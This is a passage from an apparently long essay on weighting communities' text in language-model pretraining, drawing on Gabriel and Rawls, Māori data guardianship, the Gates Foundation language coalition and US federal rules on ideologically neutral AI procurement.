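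That makes 33 passes look feasible, but a one-third share may still be too much, because past a certain point, giving a language more weight made the model worse at that language. Models predicted Arabic best when it made up 33% of the mixture for a model with 380 million parameters, 14% for one with 600 million and 10% for the largest.

Repeating a community's documents also repeats any bad text among them. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that oversampling very small languages hurts performance because it brings in more noisy text. Deas and colleagues' figures suggest that speakers wrote only a fifth of the C4 documents that a classifier assigns to their dialect. If so, a developer who repeated all of those documents 33 times would mostly be repeating adverts, keyword lists and imitations.

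### Where one community ends and another begins

The result of equal weighting also depends on who draws up the list of communities. Suppose someone splits the largest community into two denominations that hold the same views about parents. Each of the four communities now gets 25% of the weight, so the two denominations have half between them and the smallest community falls from 33% to 25%. The rate of yes answers rises from 47% to 55%. A model that always gives its most likely answer would switch from no to yes, even though the communities' views and writing have not changed.

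If every community gets equal weight, any group that wants more influence has a reason to split. A denomination that divides in two, for example, would count as two communities. Weighting by text or population doesn't have this problem, because the two new denominations' shares add up to what they had before.

People also belong to several communities at once. A Nigerian Pentecostal nurse could count as a Nigerian, a Pentecostal or a nurse, and the choice affects which disagreements the weights can correct. Desmet and colleagues found that nearly all disagreement is within ethnic groups, so reweighting those groups would barely change the results on most questions. Reweighting religious and secular people might change them a lot.

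### Principles that people who disagree could accept

Setting weights by counting pages, people or groups ignores what people believe. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) asks instead which principles people with different values could all accept as fair. He draws on what John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Rawls held that people can reasonably disagree about how to live, and that evidence and argument probably won't end the disagreement. This is a claim about people's beliefs, so it can be true even if value pluralism is false. If Rawls is right, building a model around one moral doctrine means imposing that doctrine on people who reasonably reject it.

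Fair principles might come from an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because rights reduce harm. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, don't settle who should care for a sick father. Gabriel also doubts that published codes of AI ethics amount to a consensus. Private companies wrote the largest share of the 84 documents in one review, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America were underrepresented.

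Rawls also imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks such people would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to be able to control it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. In the invented country, someone behind the veil has a 5% chance of belonging to the smallest community. If they only want the best odds of agreeing with the model, they will choose the majority's answer. If they are more worried about being in a community the model ignores, they will give the smallest community extra weight or ask for a model that adopts a user's outlook on request. The thought experiment therefore can't determine the weights until someone decides how cautious the people behind the veil are.

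Another option is to vote on the principles, which could give them democratic legitimacy. But someone would still have to set the weights by deciding whether to give votes to people or to states. The voting rule also affects the result. In the Borda example, an answer won although 60% of raters preferred another.

A standard based on reasonableness lets a model set out every reasonable view without ranking them, but it gives a lot of power to whoever defines "reasonable". Gabriel asks, but doesn't answer, whether training data should exclude people who are "manifestly unethical" or "unreasonable", and gives fundamentalists as an example of unreasonable people. For Rawls, reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation and accept that others can disagree in good faith. A strict church that doesn't try to force its rules on outsiders could meet that test, but a developer who used "reasonable"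 more loosely might exclude it.

### Views that may deserve no share

Some views, such as advocacy of persecution, arguably deserve no weight, but the counting standards can't exclude a view because of its content. If the smallest community's texts urged the state to jail people who leave the faith, equal weighting would repeat those texts 33 times, along with the rest of that community's texts. If the majority wanted the persecution, weighting by population would give that view the most weight. Gabriel accepts that developers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even ones that a society widely supports.

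This objection is convincing, but it applies to particular views, not whole communities. A developer can train a model never to recommend jailing apostates and still give the same community's views on family full weight. The developer doesn't need to delete calls for persecution from the training data either, because a model must read them to detect them, as Goldberg argues about slurs. It is harder to decide which other views to treat this way. Jailing apostates is a clear case, but a church expelling members for marrying outsiders is not, and C4's word list shows that a rule against offensive text can easily remove discussion of same-sex marriage too.

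### The moral realist's answer

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so they can ask why a mistaken view deserves any weight. Few people would want a model to say the Earth is flat in proportion to how many people believe it, and if persecution is wrong, its popularity seems just as irrelevant. Realism explains better than any method of counting views why calls for persecution deserve no weight.

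Gabriel replies that none of the main moral theories is likely to be the whole truth, because each has implications that seem badly wrong in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who had found the true theory probably couldn't convince everyone else with evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful technology could become a form of domination. An unsure realist could weight each view by how likely it is to be correct, but other people would reasonably assign different probabilities.

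The realist can fairly reply that Gabriel's fairness-based approach also depends on some values being right. It starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which communities that believe men should rule over women reject. But it depends on fewer such values, which is an advantage for a company with users all over the world.

If value pluralism is true, there might be no single correct answer about the father. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be doing the same. A realist therefore has a reason to keep unpopular views in the corpus.

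### Communities that govern their own data

So far, the developer has set the weights. Some communities want to decide for themselves whether their words go into a model at all. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of Māori speech to build speech-recognition tools. It shares data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the data, not its owner, and uses must benefit Māori. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply similar ideas to Indigenous data in general.

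Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, aims to let communities upload language and cultural data on their own terms. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, calls the scraping of the internet AI's "original sin" and doubts that a system "predominantly trained on Reddit" could be culturally representative (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). That exaggerates Reddit's role, since most of GPT-3's training text, for example, came from Common Crawl, but the complaint about consent doesn't depend on how much of the data came from Reddit.

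Noh (2026) extends the argument to whole societies in *The Data We Don't See*, claiming that those that don't govern their own cultural data let others build AI on terms they didn't choose. But a government often claims to speak for a society, and Waight and colleagues' work on scripted news shows what can happen when officials control a language's text. Smaller communities have a milder version of this problem. Reddit's moderators care less than ordinary members do about giving members a say, and the leaders of a church or tribe might also care less about this than their members do.

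Control over data protects a community from unwanted use, but it could also lead the chatbots that everyone else uses to misportray that community more. If a community keeps its own text out of general models, outsiders' accounts make up more of what those models learn about it.

### Separate models or a shared one

A community that controls its data could also train its own model, and some recent work on speech supports this. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), separate speech-recognition models for 50 languages outperformed one model trained on all 50 by an average of 2.8 points. Only eight languages gained from joint training, and the seven with the least data did better alone. *MGhana-ST* (2026) tested speech translation for four Ghanaian language varieties. Joint training made no clear difference to Ga and Twi but lowered Ewe's score from 15.5 to 8.5 and Fante's from 47.6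 to 42.5. Ewe is the least related to the others, and Fante had the least training data.

Text models can show the opposite pattern. For predicting Arabic text, adding English helped Jeha and colleagues' largest model as much as having about three times as much Arabic text. On Arabic school science questions, it helped as much as having 8 to 13 times as much Arabic text. Their smallest model gained nothing from the added English. The speech models were small, and one had to cover 50 languages, so limited capacity may explain part of the difference.

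The science result is a good argument for sharing knowledge but not for sharing values. The questions were translated from English, and facts about plants and magnets are the same in both languages, while views on caring for parents differ. A model that learns its science from English text may also pick up English-language attitudes, though nobody measured whether this happened.

A shared model is also cheaper than separate ones. Fifty speech models take up fifty times the storage of one, and few small communities could afford to train a leading chatbot. A shared model can also be almost as accurate, since the global news model described earlier nearly matched the regional ones.

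People also benefit from hearing other communities' views. A daughter in a strict religious community might want to know how families elsewhere divide the care of an ailing father, but she couldn't learn this from a model trained only on her community's text. Her neighbours might prefer that she not learn it, which is another reason not to assume that a community's leaders speak for all its members.

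One compromise is to pretrain a shared model and then train a separate version for each community, as Agarwal and colleagues did for five countries. Each community could then control its own post-training data while still using knowledge from everyone's text. However, the five country models remained too similar to each other.

### The Gates Foundation's language coalition

The largest recent effort to include more communities concerns language. On September 21, 2026, 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, adopted a five-year goal to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language and voice (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). They plan to build shared data, measure progress, turn the data into working tools and protect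 users' privacy and consent.

Voice data matters because many people speak a language they rarely write online. According to Pollard, Google is funding a project to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, admitted that the company's products lag in many African languages.

The coalition has yet to settle who will control the data, and expects to work out its governance over the coming year. The joint commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promises consent, local ownership and data sovereignty, but also promises to make non-proprietary data "open to every builder". These aims can conflict. Te Hiku's licence lets it refuse a company whose plans wouldn't benefit Māori, which it couldn't do under a standard open licence.

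Its goal is also to give people access to AI, not to represent their values. A chatbot could speak excellent Hausa and still give advice about parents that mostly reflects English text.

### US rules on ideological neutrality

Governments can influence how much weight each community gets through the AI models they buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply it to the language models they buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

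Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, they must ask sellers for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of how the model works, and they may ask about pretraining and post-training. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it. The Department of Energy put the memo into effect in May with *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).

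The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, later drafted a contract clause that repeated the ban on ideological judgments. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the March draft had no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. CGP, a contractors' group, said that companies that only integrate or use someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality (CGP, 2026).

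The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It drops the ban and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

A day later, the Pentagon issued stricter guidance, which gives purchasing staff template language for enforcing both principles and describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The GSA's softer wording therefore hasn't replaced the government-wide policy.

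The neutrality principle restricts what developers do on purpose, so it barely covers a lean that comes from the corpus. Without anyone intending it, a model could absorb the imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found between left- and right-leaning documents. A developer who reweighted communities to correct the imbalance would be making a deliberate choice, which officials might see as an ideological judgment. The exception for judgments that a user prompts is easier to apply. It would let a federal employee ask for a Confucian view of caring for an ailing father, but it gives no guidance on what a neutral model should tell an employee who just asks what to do.
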